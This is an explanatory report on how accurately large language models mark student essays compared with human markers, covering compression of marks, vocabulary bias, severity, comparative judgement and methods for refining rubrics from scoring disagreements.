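The OpRaise project, led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi, tested whether general-purpose models could mark undergraduate psychology essays. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, drew on 761 essays from 50 modules, volunteered by 125 students at three British universities. The universities had already marked the essays from 0 to 100 in the usual way. British universities group such marks into bands: a first (70 or more), a 2:1 (60 to 69), a 2:2 (50 to 59) and a third (40 to 49).

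Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked the same essays. The researchers wrote 27 versions of the instructions by varying three things. The model got no rubric, only the band boundaries, or the full rubric. It got no information about the usual distribution of marks, the distribution alone, or the distribution with a warning about bias. It gave a mark straight away, scored each criterion first, or chose a band and then a mark within it. The researchers used 153 of the essays to pick the best version for each model, then applied that version to all 761. Because the results include those 153 essays, they may slightly overstate how well the models marked.

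The table compares the human marks with an average of the three models' marks that gave more weight to the more accurate models.

| University | Essays | Same band as human | Average gap in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

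The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* summarises the result as a match "around half the time". That fits the unweighted average of the three universities' match rates, but Manchester Metropolitan supplied most of the essays, and the rate across all 761 essays is about 44%.

The researchers suspect that the range of marks explains the differences between universities. It was narrowest at Cambridge, where students wrote all the essays in invigilated exams, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where all the essays were coursework. If nearly every essay deserves a mark between 58 and 72, a machine that always gives about 65 will rarely be far out. However, a narrow range usually lowers QWK and rank correlation, because the scorer has to put very similar essays in the right order. Cambridge still had the highest values on both, so something else probably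 helped there, perhaps the exam format or more consistent human marking. Whatever the reason, a university can't assume that another university's results will hold for its own essays.

OpRaise compares the machine scores throughout with the universities' routine marks, after their usual moderation. It acknowledges that these marks are imperfect, and at Cambridge the machine agreed with the human markers about as well as two human markers would be expected to agree. The comparison can't show how many of the mismatches were the human marker's mistake. Newer models have since replaced all three models in the study, so the results are better evidence of which errors to look for than of how often current models make them.

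### Marks pulled towards the middle

All three models marked the best essays lower than people did, and the weakest essays higher. On average, an essay that a person had marked 75 got several points less from the models, and one marked 50 got several points more. The models' marks matched people's on average only in the upper 50s to low 60s. A six-point drop, for example, would take an essay from 75 to 69, just below the 70 needed for a first.

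The researchers tried to correct the low marks by revising the instructions, but even the best version still had the problem. Averaging the three models' marks didn't solve it either, because all three were too low.

OpRaise measured the effect with a compression score, which is 1 when the machine's marks are as spread out as the human marks. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham.

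Some compression would appear even if the machine were perfect. An essay with an unusually high mark is often a good essay that was also marked generously. A machine that gave every essay its true score would give such essays lower marks on average, and so would seem to pull marks towards the middle. If the human marks have reliability ρ, the perfect machine's marks would have a standard deviation √ρ times that of the human marks, or 0.82 times when ρ is 0.67. Claude's score at Nottingham might therefore reflect only ordinary error in the human marks, assuming that OpRaise compared standard deviations.

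Gemini's 0.47 is much harder to explain this way. It would require a ρ of 0.22, which would mean that more than three-quarters of the variation in the Cambridge marks was error. Moderated marks are unlikely to contain that much error, so at least some of the compression is probably real.

Blind re-marking could separate the two causes. Suppose experts re-mark a sample of essays that originally got about 75. If the new marks also average 75, the machine is scoring good work too low. If they average 71, generous first marks explain part of the gap.

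### Vocabulary, sentence complexity and length

The machine marks in the OpRaise study also tended to be higher for essays that were longer, used a wider range of words, had more complex sentences or did more to connect their ideas. These effects were small but statistically significant. Vocabulary range had the strongest effect on the combined mark, and this effect came more from Gemini and Claude than from GPT. Human marks had almost no relationship with any of these features.

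The University of Cambridge describes this as rewarding "style over substance", which slightly overstates the evidence. A correlation can't prove that a model gave an essay extra marks for its vocabulary, because essays with a wide vocabulary may also have some other quality that raised their scores. Rewriting an essay in plainer words without changing its argument would be a more direct test. If experts gave both versions the same mark but the model gave them different marks, the vocabulary would be the likely reason.

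The correlation between scores and essay length also varies between studies. Kucia and colleagues tested open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on three essay collections. On ASAP 2.0, a set of American school essays, human scores correlated with length at 0.71 and the best model's at 0.47. On ELLIPSE, the set of essays by English learners, the model's scores correlated more strongly with length than the human scores did, at 0.33 against 0.18. On DREsS, another collection of learners' essays, the figures were almost the same, at 0.39 and 0.37.

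A machine that gives too much credit for length on one test may give length less credit than human raters do on another. A high correlation between length and score does not show that a scorer is at fault, since better essays are often longer.

### Why a second model is a weak check on the first

Having the same model mark every essay twice can reveal an occasional slip, but a mark that is six points too low the first time will usually be six points too low again, because the models are so consistent. When OpRaise tested repeat marking on 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%.

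Using a different model helps only slightly. The QWK between any two of the three models was above 0.74, while their combined mark had a QWK of only 0.33 to 0.61 with human marks, so the models must have departed from the human marks in similar ways.

All three models gave the same band to only 56% of essays. At least two of them agreed in more than 99% of cases, but this is to be expected. Almost all the disagreements were between neighbouring bands, and when three marks fall into two bands, at least two must match.

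Comparing two models' scores reveals fewer errors when the models make many of the same ones. Suppose 100 essays deserve a first, and models A and B each wrongly give 40 of them a 2:1. If the models' errors were unrelated, B would give a first to about 24 of the 40 essays that A got wrong, and a comparison would reveal those 24 errors. If the models have 32 errors in common, the comparison reveals only eight of A's errors. On the other 32 essays, two independent markers seem to have agreed on a 2:1.

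A second model can help a university choose essays for people to read. For 44% of essays in the OpRaise study, the models did not all agree on the band, and those would be a reasonable place to start. But agreement between models is a poor reason to leave an essay unread, because a second model is more likely to repeat the first model's errors than a human reader is, even though the human may make as many errors overall.

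### Conflicting results on severity

Studies disagree about whether LLM scorers are too harsh or too lenient. Kucia and colleagues found them too harsh, especially on grammar. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, their best model, only the names of the traits and the scale. On ELLIPSE, where scores run from 1 to 5, its scores averaged 1.04 points below those of human raters for grammar and 1.05 below for conventions. The gap for cohesion was only 0.12.

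The grammar errors were nearly all in the same direction. The average error was 1.04 points when the researchers counted direction and 1.06 when they ignored it. A sample of only five essays was enough to detect the bias, and adding a point to every grammar score would remove most of it. A similar correction would not work for content scores on DREsS, because the errors went in both directions. The model scored content only 0.18 points too high on average, but the typical error was 0.73 points.

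Other studies found that AI models marked more leniently than humans. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria (reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, 2026). The human markers' average was 66.1 out of 100, and the models' average was higher in seven of eight tests, although one of the differences was not statistically significant.

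The 40-mark gap in the news story between the AI and human grades for an essay was on a single criterion, organisation. Overall, the models' marks ranged from 24 below the human marker's to 21 above, which is still enough to move an essay by two bands.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a GPT grader labelled "harsh" gave Estonian school-leaving essays an average of 18.2 points out of 27, while human graders averaged 13.95. However, *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that ChatGPT was stricter than human raters.

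Looking at each criterion separately resolves part of the conflict. In the study by Kay and colleagues, the largest average gap on the lenient side was 16.1 marks, for content, and the largest on the harsh side was 8 marks, for presentation. Kucia and colleagues found a similar pattern, with strict scores for correct English and neutral or generous scores for content. The same model could therefore seem harsh on a test of grammar and lenient on a test of ideas.

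The ELLIPSE essays came from English learners, but the model's instructions did not mention the writers' age or first language. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters adjust their expectations for such students, while the model may default to the standard of an ideal native speaker. Researchers could test this by adding these details to the instructions and scoring the essays again.

Compression can also make one machine look harsh in one class and lenient in another. Suppose a machine halves the distance between each human mark and 62:

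$$\text{machine mark} = 62 + 0.5 \times (\text{human mark} - 62)$$

A class with a human average of 70 would get a machine average of 66, and its teacher would complain of harsh marking, while a class with a human average of 54 would get 58, which would seem generous.

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (2026) fits this explanation. According to a summary by the news site gentic.news, the models scored short or undeveloped essays higher than human raters did, and scored longer essays with minor grammar or spelling errors lower. Human raters usually give short, undeveloped essays low scores, so these differences bring the scores of the two groups of essays closer together.

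In an extreme case, Kay and colleagues' statistical model predicts that an LLM would give about 66 to an essay that a human marked 50, and about 67 to one that a human marked 80. They chose essays to cover a wide range of marks, and only one person had marked each essay, so some of the extreme human marks were probably wrong. But errors in the human marks alone could hardly explain such a small difference between the LLM's marks.

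How severely a model marks depends on how people use it. GPT-5.1 gave an average mark of 62.5 when it had only the rubric and a single essay, but 73.4 when it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. The typical essay rose from a 2:1 to a first, although the essays, rubric and model were the same. Kay and colleagues speculate that marks drifted upwards during the chat, but they used the same essay order every time and did not analyse its effect. Showing the models some human marks, with or without feedback, left their averages about 2 to 5 marks above the human average.

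These gaps don't show whether the machine or the human raters were wrong. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* notes that human raters seemed to overlook spelling and grammar mistakes. If a rubric has a separate criterion for grammar, a rater who forgives errors because the meaning is clear may be misapplying the rubric. In that case, adding a point to the machine's grammar scores to match the human scores would copy the raters' error. Experts need to read some of the essays against the rubric before deciding which scores to correct.

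### How comparative judgement works

*Can you find the AI howler?* (2025) describes how No More Marking first tried asking an LLM for marks, which it compared with the average marks from a large group of teachers. The two often agreed, but in a significant minority of cases they did not, and some of the LLM's decisions were baffling. In one example, the LLM preferred the weaker of two pieces, and everyone who later reviewed the pair agreed with the teachers.

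The company then switched the LLM to comparative judgement, which it already used with teachers. A judge reads two pieces of writing and chooses the better one, without scoring either. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the idea in 1927. *Comparative Judgement* (2023), by the English exam board AQA, explains it using height. People are poor at guessing a stranger's height, but they can nearly always tell which of two people is taller.

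A computer turns the choices into a scale. In a common version of the method, each piece has a quality value, and the chance that piece A beats piece B depends on the difference between their values, a and b:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If the values are equal, each piece has a 50% chance of winning. If A is one unit higher, it should win 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%. The computer looks for the values that best fit all the judges' choices. Judges don't have to compare every pair, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the scale will put A above C.

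No More Marking's scale runs from about 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40. The company recommends that AI make 90% of the choices and teachers 10%, which is enough for teachers to see each piece twice.

### Disagreements between teachers and AI

The company builds a scale from the AI's choices and then checks each teacher's choice against it. If the scale puts two pieces at 643 and 644 and a teacher prefers the first, that counts as a disagreement, but a trivial one. If the piece the teacher chose is 100 points below the other, someone has probably made a mistake.

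No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* covers about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils aged 11 to 14 at 177 British schools. Teachers made 133,983 choices, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. In four earlier national projects, agreement was between 80% and 85%. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that two people agree about 85% of the time.

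Most of the 22,913 disagreements were small. Half were 15 points or less, and 90% were 45 points or less. Only 324, or 0.24% of all the teachers' choices, were larger than 80 points.

In 2025 the company reported that, across nearly 200,000 pieces, human error explained all the very large disagreements. It found some AI errors among the smaller ones. Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, say that the human errors behind large disagreements include pressing the wrong button and being misled by bad handwriting. In one case from No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias?*, the teacher reviewed her choice and conceded that untidy handwriting had influenced her too much.

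Other research on handwriting is mixed. The education magazine Tes reports that a 2005 review by Michelle Meadows and Lucy Billington found many studies in which handwriting affected marks, and more recent studies of formal exam marking in which it did not. Training and detailed mark schemes may make formal examiners less susceptible to this effect than a teacher who chooses quickly between two pieces.

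No More Marking made a weaker claim in 2026. *What to do if you spot an AI error*, which the company updated in March, says that 0.5–1% of cases are larger disagreements that need an explanation. Human error causes most of them, but a small number are real AI errors. These typically involve unusual responses, such as a very short answer where the task called for an essay.

The most common AI error occurs before judging, when the AI converts handwriting into typed text. No More Marking's *AI handwriting transcriptions* explains that the AI predicts likely next words, so it may turn a young child's loops and dots into a sophisticated sentence. The piece then wins comparisons it should lose. For this reason, the company does not use AI to judge writing by Year 1 children, who are aged five or six.

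### Whether the reviewers were blind

No More Marking sells this system. Christodoulou is its director of education and Wheadon its chief executive, and their article ends by inviting schools to try the AI judges. Their findings may still be right, but the company has a commercial interest in blaming the large disagreements on people, so it matters how the reviewers reached their conclusions.

The reviews do not appear to have been blind. Christodoulou examines the big disagreements after every assessment, and schools receive a report that lists human–AI disagreements in order of size. The company does not describe hiding which choice was the AI's, and the teacher who reconsidered her decision knew which choice was her own. A reviewer who expects the AI to be right may look harder for the teacher's mistake.

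The typed transcriptions can also hide the AI's errors. If the AI has turned an unreadable script into good prose, a reviewer who reads only the typed version will agree with the AI and conclude that bad handwriting misled the teacher. The reviewer has to compare the transcription with the original before deciding whether the AI or the teacher was wrong.

The method also exposes human slips more than AI slips, because it compares a single choice by one teacher with a scale that combines thousands of choices by the AI. One careless choice by the AI has little effect on that scale, but a teacher who presses the wrong button creates an obvious disagreement. Many of the largest disagreements are therefore likely to be human slips, even if the AI makes as many careless choices as teachers do. The company could check this by building a scale from teachers' choices alone and comparing individual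 AI choices with it.

A fairer review would show experts the handwriting and a checked transcription of both pieces, without saying which piece the teacher or the AI chose. It should also include pairs on which the teacher and the AI agreed, because reviewing only their disagreements would miss the errors they share.

Some of the explanations are easy to confirm even without a blind review. A teacher who pressed the wrong button can say so. Teachers also see each piece twice, which helps because pressing the wrong button usually affects one choice, while both teachers are likely to choose against a piece the AI has greatly overrated.

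The company uses a statistic called infit to find such pieces. Infit is high when the choices about a piece conflict more than the scale would predict. The results page marks these pieces in red, and a typical secondary school has about four. Most of these flags are not caused by AI errors, since writing of uneven quality is also hard to judge consistently. If the AI is clearly wrong, the school can delete its choices and have the piece judged again.

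### One assessor who scored an essay twice

Human scorers can also be inconsistent. In *LLMs Can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), an assessor scored one essay twice and gave different scores on four of the nine criteria. One essay is too small a sample to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that a machine's score may differ from a person's because the person is inconsistent.

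The models' marks varied less when the same essay was marked repeatedly. Kay and colleagues had each model mark 15 essays five times, and the standard deviation of the overall marks for the same essay was typically 1.5 for GPT-4o and 2.0 for GPT-5.1.

Averaging several scores reduces this kind of inconsistency but does not remove a consistent bias, whether the scorers are people or machines. If every teacher in a school marks down untidy handwriting, a second reading by a colleague will not correct the bias.

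### Mistakes and legitimate differences of judgement

Some disagreements between scorers involve no error. A score is a mistake if the scorer would withdraw it after seeing a relevant fact, such as a paragraph they overlooked or a rubric level they misread. In a legitimate difference, both scorers know the same facts and can defend their scores from the response and the rubric.

The easiest way to tell a mistake from a difference in judgment is to show each scorer the other's evidence and ask whether they want to change anything. One teacher conceded that handwriting had influenced her, which was a mistake. No More Marking also describes cases in which one teacher can't make sense of a young child's script and chooses the other piece, while a second teacher works out the meaning and thinks the script is better. If they disagree about how much a reader should have to work out, neither has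 made a mistake, and someone has to decide what the assessment should reward.

The size of the gap between two scores is not a reliable sign of error. Examiners in the Thai bar exam gave the same answer 1 and 7 because they disagreed about the rules, while a one-point difference can come from a simple misreading.

A machine's score can also be defensible when it differs from a person's. OpRaise's advisers wanted further human review when the two scores differed widely, without assuming that either was right. But a machine applies the same weighting to every essay. If it gives slightly more weight to grammar, for example, the programme should decide whether it wants that, even if the rubric allows it.

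### Error types and the checks that find them

The last two rows of the table cover an error that causes no disagreement and a disagreement that involves no error.

| Type | How it shows itself | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine pulls marks towards the middle | Strong essays get too little, weak essays too much, and the marks are less spread out | Blind expert marking of essays from the top and bottom of the range |
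| Machine is steadily harsh or lenient on one criterion | Scores on that criterion differ from human scores in the same direction on most essays | Comparison by criterion on a small sample, then an expert reading against the rubric |
| Machine rewards style | A wordier version of the same argument gets a higher mark | Rescoring after a rewrite that changes only the style |
| Severity changes with the set-up | The average moves when the instructions or the chat change | Rescoring a fixed set of essays after every change, in different orders |
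| Machine misreads handwriting | A barely readable script gets a surprisingly high score | Comparison of the transcription with the original |
| Machine misjudges an unusual response | A very short or odd response gets an ordinary or high score | Condition codes, high infit and a human reading |
| Person presses the wrong button | One choice conflicts with a large gap on the scale | A list of disagreements by size, with a question to the judge |
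| Handwriting misleads a person | The handwritten version gets a lower score than an accurate typed copy | Blind scoring of the typed copy |
| Person scores inconsistently | The same person gives the same essay different scores | Repeat essays hidden among new ones |
| Machine and person share an error | The scores agree | Blind expert review of a random sample that includes agreed scores |
| Legitimate difference of judgement | Both scorers can support their scores from the response and the rubric | Discussion between experts after each has seen the other's evidence |

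## Using disagreements to improve the rubric

If an unclear rubric caused a disagreement, correcting the disputed score helps only one student, and raters and machines will keep scoring similar responses differently. A programme that has recorded the causes of its disagreements can find the unclear wording and rewrite it.

### The refinement cycle

The work has six steps.

1. Collect the discrepancies. Reviewers score a sample of responses blind and list every criterion on which their score differs from the machine's or from another person's.
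2. Sort them by cause. Some come from a slip by a person, some from a machine's false claim about the text, and some from wording that has two reasonable readings.
3. Find the criterion where the wording problems cluster, and the question that people and machines keep answering differently.
4. Rewrite that criterion. Often this means adding one rule and a sample response that shows how to apply it.
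5. Rescore the disputed responses to see whether the new wording settles them.
6. Test the new wording on responses that nobody used in the rewriting.

Sorting matters because a new rule can fix only one of these causes. If a teacher pressed the wrong button, changing the rubric would not have prevented the error. If an LLM scorer misapplies a rule that people find clear, the developers can explain the rule in the model's instructions without changing the rubric. A scoring engine doesn't use the rubric as input, so a new rule affects its scores only after developers retrain it on human scores that follow the rule.

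### An example: whether a paraphrase counts

Suppose students read a newspaper article about a new bypass and write essays on whether the bypass helped the town. One criterion, "uses relevant evidence", gives a point for each relevant piece of evidence from the article, up to two. Reviewers score 200 essays blind, compare their scores with an LLM scorer's, and find 20 disagreements on this criterion.

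Of the 20 disagreements, 14 are about whether a paraphrase counts as evidence. For example, the article says that traffic on the High Street fell from 9,000 vehicles a day to 5,500, and one student wrote, without quoting, that more than a third of the traffic had gone. The machine gave a point for a sentence like this in nine essays where the reviewer gave none, and only the reviewer gave the point in the other five. In the remaining six disagreements, the machine missed a quotation in three essays, the reviewer missed a quotation in two, and they disagreed in one about whether a quotation was relevant.

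Since the 14 disagreements go in both directions, making the machine stricter or more lenient would not solve the problem. The experts have to settle what the criterion means. They decide that paraphrase should count, because the task is meant to test whether students can use a source, which they can do without copying its words. They add a rule: "A paraphrase counts if it accurately gives specific information from the article." Below it they put two samples. The sentence about a third of the traffic earns the point, but "Bypasses reduce traffic" does not, because the student could have written it without reading the article.

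The machine and two raters who took no part in the rewriting then score 200 new essays independently. Suppose the machine now disagrees with the first rater about paraphrase on three essays, down from 14. That drop is too large to put down to chance, but the new essays might contain fewer paraphrases, so someone should count them. The team should also check whether the two raters agree with each other more often than raters did before. If they don't, the rule may have made the machine more consistent with one rater without making the criterion clearer to people.

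### When the old human scores stop being the right standard

Testing the new rubric on essays that already have human scores saves money. But if the revision has changed what the criterion means, the results can be badly misleading, because those scores were based on the old meaning.

Suppose 30 of last year's essays contain a paraphrase that would earn a point under the new rule. Under the old wording, human raters gave the point to 12 of these essays and withheld it from 18. A machine that followed the new rule perfectly would give the point to all 30, so it would disagree with the old scores on 18 essays. A machine that perfectly followed a rule that paraphrase never counts would disagree on only 12. A team that chose between the two rules by their agreement with last year's scores would therefore choose never to count paraphrase, the rule its experts had rejected.

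People can fix this by scoring the test essays again under the new rule. A full rescoring may be unnecessary if the rule matches what nearly all the raters were already doing. The team can check by rescoring about 50 of the old essays and counting how many scores change.

In *When Rubrics Change*, Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) treat every rubric as defining its own correct scores, and their results suggest that a machine can't produce the scores for a new rubric by itself. They used 500 American school essays that people had scored on six critical-thinking rubrics, including one for the use of counterarguments. A small model trained on four of the rubrics and tested on new essays with the other two matched the human score 40% of the time on a five-level scale. GPT-5, which read the new rubric without any training, matched it 53% of the time. These rubrics measure different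 skills, so switching between them is a much bigger change than adding a rule about paraphrase.

Raters' standards can also shift when the rubric hasn't changed. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading text written by language models, calls this "criteria drift". Participants needed criteria to grade, but they worked out what their criteria were by grading. Some added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted the ones they had. One gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. If essay raters behave the same way, the first and last scores in a batch may follow different standards. This is a reason to settle the new rule in discussion before rescoring, and then to rescore from the first essay.

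### Rules that fit only the responses already seen

A team that has just studied 14 disputed essays can easily overfit, writing a rule that suits those essays and few others. In the bypass example, all 14 paraphrases might happen to contain a number, and the experts might write that a paraphrase counts if it includes a figure from the article. The rule would settle every dispute in the sample but fail on an essay that accurately paraphrases the mayor's objection to the bypass without citing a figure.

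*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether people who revised their criteria after reading a model's output had come to understand better what they wanted or were only reacting to peculiarities of that output. It's hard to tell which from the revised criteria alone.

LLM scorers overfit to examples too. *CoTAL* (2025), a method for scoring classroom assessments, puts a single corrected example in the model's instructions, aimed at the model's most persistent error. The team had earlier used several, but the model tended to overfit. Teachers review the scores and explanations and agree on changes to the questions, rubrics and instructions. The paper leaves measuring how much those changes help to later work.

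Testing many versions on the same essays causes a less obvious kind of overfitting. Suppose ten versions of a rubric all have a true agreement of 70%. On 100 essays, the measured agreement for each would typically be off by four or five points. If those errors were independent, the best result would be about seven points too high. Versions tested on the same essays tend to share their errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but part of the top version's lead is still due to chance. To avoid this, a team can check each revision on responses that no earlier round has used, as Pu, Li and colleagues do in *RubricWorld* (2026), though every round then needs more human scores.

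### A business-school criterion with four parts

Scoring disagreements led Peregrine Global Services, which sells an AI-scored critical-thinking test, to rewrite one of its criteria. Two of its employees describe the study in *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), a sponsored article published by AACSB, an association of business schools. The company took 50 student responses from each of five disciplines, including ethics and leadership. Ten or 11 faculty members independently scored each set on five criteria, from 0 to 4. The AI scored the same responses using only the rubric.

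According to the company, the AI agreed with faculty in all five disciplines at least as well as faculty agreed with one another. Agreement was weaker on Criterion 2, which covered whether a student identified assumptions, recognised biases, explored other perspectives and addressed ethical considerations. Survey researchers call an item like this "double-barreled" because it combines questions that may have different answers.

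Two level descriptions in Peregrine Global Services' *A Framework for Measuring Critical Thinking* show how raters can disagree when one level combines several requirements. At level 2, a student uses some context and perspectives and "begins to recognize personal bias". At level 3, a student must be aware of bias, question assumptions, and explore both alternative viewpoints and ethical considerations. A response that explores other viewpoints very well but never mentions ethics doesn't fit either level. One rater may give it a 3 for its strengths, and another may give it a 2 because it leaves out ethics. The company could solve this by scoring each element separately, or by stating how many elements a response needs for a 3.

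Faculty also disagreed more with one another on this criterion, which is the best evidence that the wording was at fault. The company's figures from live scoring are less convincing. Faculty at 13 institutions could change the AI's scores, and they changed the Criterion 2 score for 719 of 7,406 responses, or 9.7%. That was the highest rate of any criterion, but the others were only slightly lower, at roughly 8% or 9%. Of the Criterion 2 changes, 80.7% raised the score, most often from 2 to 3. Ambiguous wording alone would probably lead to a more even mix of raised and lowered scores. AACSB's article suggests that people give credit for perspective-taking that a student only implies, while the AI gives credit only when it is explicit. That would be a difference in severity, and splitting the criterion would not remove it.

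Peregrine has a commercial interest in these conclusions, since a fault in the rubric is easier to fix than a fault in the product it sells. The article gives no agreement values for individual criteria but refers readers to a longer company paper. The company has since rewritten Criterion 2 and now has the AI find evidence before it scores, but the article doesn't report whether agreement has improved. Any later improvement could come from either change.

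### A model that revises its own rubric

Researchers have also tried to automate the cycle. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, had language models rewrite the rubrics the models used for scoring. Each run used 200 essays with human scores, 100 to learn from and 100 to compare versions of the rubric.

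In each round, the model scores ten essays and writes a rationale for each score. It is then given the current rubric, its rationales and scores, and the human scores, and is asked to look for patterns in its errors and write a better rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if it has a higher QWK on the 100 comparison essays. After ten rounds, the best version is finally tested on essays that were not used in the revision.

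The researchers tested five models on one ASAP essay task, scored from 1 to 6, and on TOEFL11, a collection of essays written by non-native English speakers and scored low, medium or high. The revised rubrics produced a higher QWK than the official human-written rubric for four of the five models on ASAP, by up to 0.47, but for only two on TOEFL11, by up to 0.19.

They also compared three starting points: the official rubric, a shortened version of it, and a single sentence that gave only the scale.

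| Starting rubric | ASAP, before → after | TOEFL11, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Official rubric | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Shortened rubric | 0.33 → 0.41 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| Scale only | 0.17 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.64 |

The single sentence led to the best final rubric on both sets of essays. It contained no criteria, so the model must have inferred them from the essays, the human scores and its general knowledge of writing. This is good evidence that a model can infer a lot about what raters reward, but it doesn't show that the inferred criteria are better. Even the best ASAP result in the table is well below the customary 0.70.

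The revised rubrics contained more explicit rules of the form "if the essay does this, give that score", along with bold type and a summary table. No expert checked whether the rules made sense as a description of good writing. People contributed only the official rubric and the original scores, and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was the only criterion for choosing which version to keep.

### Putting the model's questions to an expert

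Scored examples show which answers earned a 2, but they may not explain what a technical phrase in the rubric means. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes GradeHITL, a method that lets the model generate questions about such phrases for a person to answer. GradeHITL builds on GradeOpt, an earlier system that revises grading guidelines automatically.

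GPT-4o first scores a batch of answers, and the system finds those where the model's score differs from the human score. The model then writes questions about the rubric, details of the scored examples, or how fully an answer must show an idea. A grading expert replies to the questions linked to the model's least confident scores. Because there are too many questions for one person, another language model replies to the others. The system drops any reply that leads to wrong scores on a validation set and uses the rest to write extra rules for applying the rubric.

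The researchers left the experts' original question, key concepts and scoring rubric unchanged because they feared that edits could distort the intended scoring. The extra rules can still contradict the rubric, but a reviewer can at least compare the two.

The data were 1,376 short answers that teachers wrote to six questions about teaching mathematics. The answers were scored on three levels, and the averages in the table weight the six questions equally.

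| Method | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric alone | 62% | 0.56 |
| GradeOpt, no expert answers | 80% | 0.74 |
| GradeHITL | 82% | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement came from automatic revision, and the questions and answers added little. GradeHITL had higher exact agreement than GradeOpt on every question, but each test set had only about 46 answers, so a gain of two or three percentage points amounts to about one answer per question. On QWK, GradeHITL tied with GradeOpt on one question and did slightly worse on another.

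GradeHITL's small gain over GradeOpt depended on which answers it used. The system normally uses a selector that has learned which question-and-answer pairs tend to improve the scores. When Li and colleagues picked the pairs at random instead, average exact agreement fell back to GradeOpt's level. They did not test a version in which the language model answered all the questions, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the expert.

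Agreement with existing scores may also be the wrong way to judge the expert's contribution. In the bypass example, the expert had to decide whether paraphrase should count, which past scores could not settle. An expert who answers a model-generated question may be making the same kind of decision, and the right answer might lower agreement with the old scores.

### Repairing one confusion at a time

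Automatic methods often show a model a mixed batch of errors and ask for a better rubric. If some scores in the batch are too high and others too low, the model may produce vague advice that tries to correct both. In *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the errors before asking for a better rubric.

Their method starts with a confusion matrix, a table of machine scores against human scores like the one for Engines A and B. It selects the four most common confusions, such as giving a 1 to answers that deserve a 0. For each confusion, a language model reads the wrongly scored answers, the scorer's reasoning, and some borderline answers that the scorer got right. The model then diagnoses the problem and writes a few rules. The method tests these rules separately and in combination, keeps the most promising versions, and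 repeats this for up to six rounds.

One task shows both the value and the main risk of this approach. Primary school pupils had to explain how a falcon sees a pigeon. Light travels to the pigeon, reflects off it and enters the falcon's eyes, and the falcon's brain processes the image. An answer with one or two of these steps deserved a 2, and an answer with no accurate step deserved a 1. At first the machine gave 24 answers a 1 instead of the 2 they deserved, because it penalised them for the steps they left out.

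The first new rule gave a 2 to any answer with at least one correct element. It cut these errors from 24 to four, but the machine now gave a 2 to nine answers that deserved a 1. A second rule required an identifiable step in the light's journey, so that a vague remark about seeing would stay at 1. This reduced the number of undeserved 2s from nine to five, while the original errors stayed at four. Cohen's kappa for the task rose from 0.02 to 0.49 after the first rule and to 0.55 after the second.

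Chu and colleagues tested the new method on three collections of short answers: high-school physics, primary school science and teachers' answers about mathematics teaching. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, average kappa was 0.22 with the expert rubric alone, 0.47 with GradeOpt and 0.56 with the new method. The separate rules were more useful than the combined ones and formed the best final version in 93% of cases. The new method cost about $2 per task, compared with $5 for GradeOpt.

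Some accuracy gains are less impressive than they look. On one yes-or-no criterion in physics, exact agreement rose from 15% to 90%, but kappa was −0.02, which means agreement was no better than chance. Nearly all the answers must have deserved the same score, and the machine had apparently learned to give that score.

Experts contribute only the original rubric and scores to this cycle, although the researchers point out that teachers can read the finished rules before using them. One of the paper's own examples shows why they should, because it contains a conflict that an expert could quickly spot. The method produced a rule that an answer must include specific calculations, to stop the machine giving a 1 for vague praise of a pupil's work. Read literally, that rule would give a 0 to an answer the paper presents as a correct 1, in which a teacher explains how the pupil found a unit rate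 but includes no calculation.

### Counting the errors that a revision creates

The falcon example shows why a team should count new errors separately from corrected ones. Suppose a machine scores 80 of 100 answers correctly. If a revision corrects six of the 20 wrong scores and introduces errors in two of the 80 correct ones, agreement rises from 80% to 84%. Agreement would also rise to 84% if the revision corrected 16 scores and introduced 12 errors, but then 12 students would have lost a correct score.

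For every change to a rubric, Pu and colleagues count the scores it corrects and the scores it spoils, and they found that the same change can help one version and harm another. In one example, they made the same edit to two versions of a rubric for school essays. In the first version, it corrected 41 scores and spoiled 10, and agreement rose from 27.4% to 33.6%. In the second, it corrected seven and spoiled 23, and agreement fell from 28.6% to 25.4%. A rule that improved one school's rubric may therefore harm another's, so each team has to test it again.

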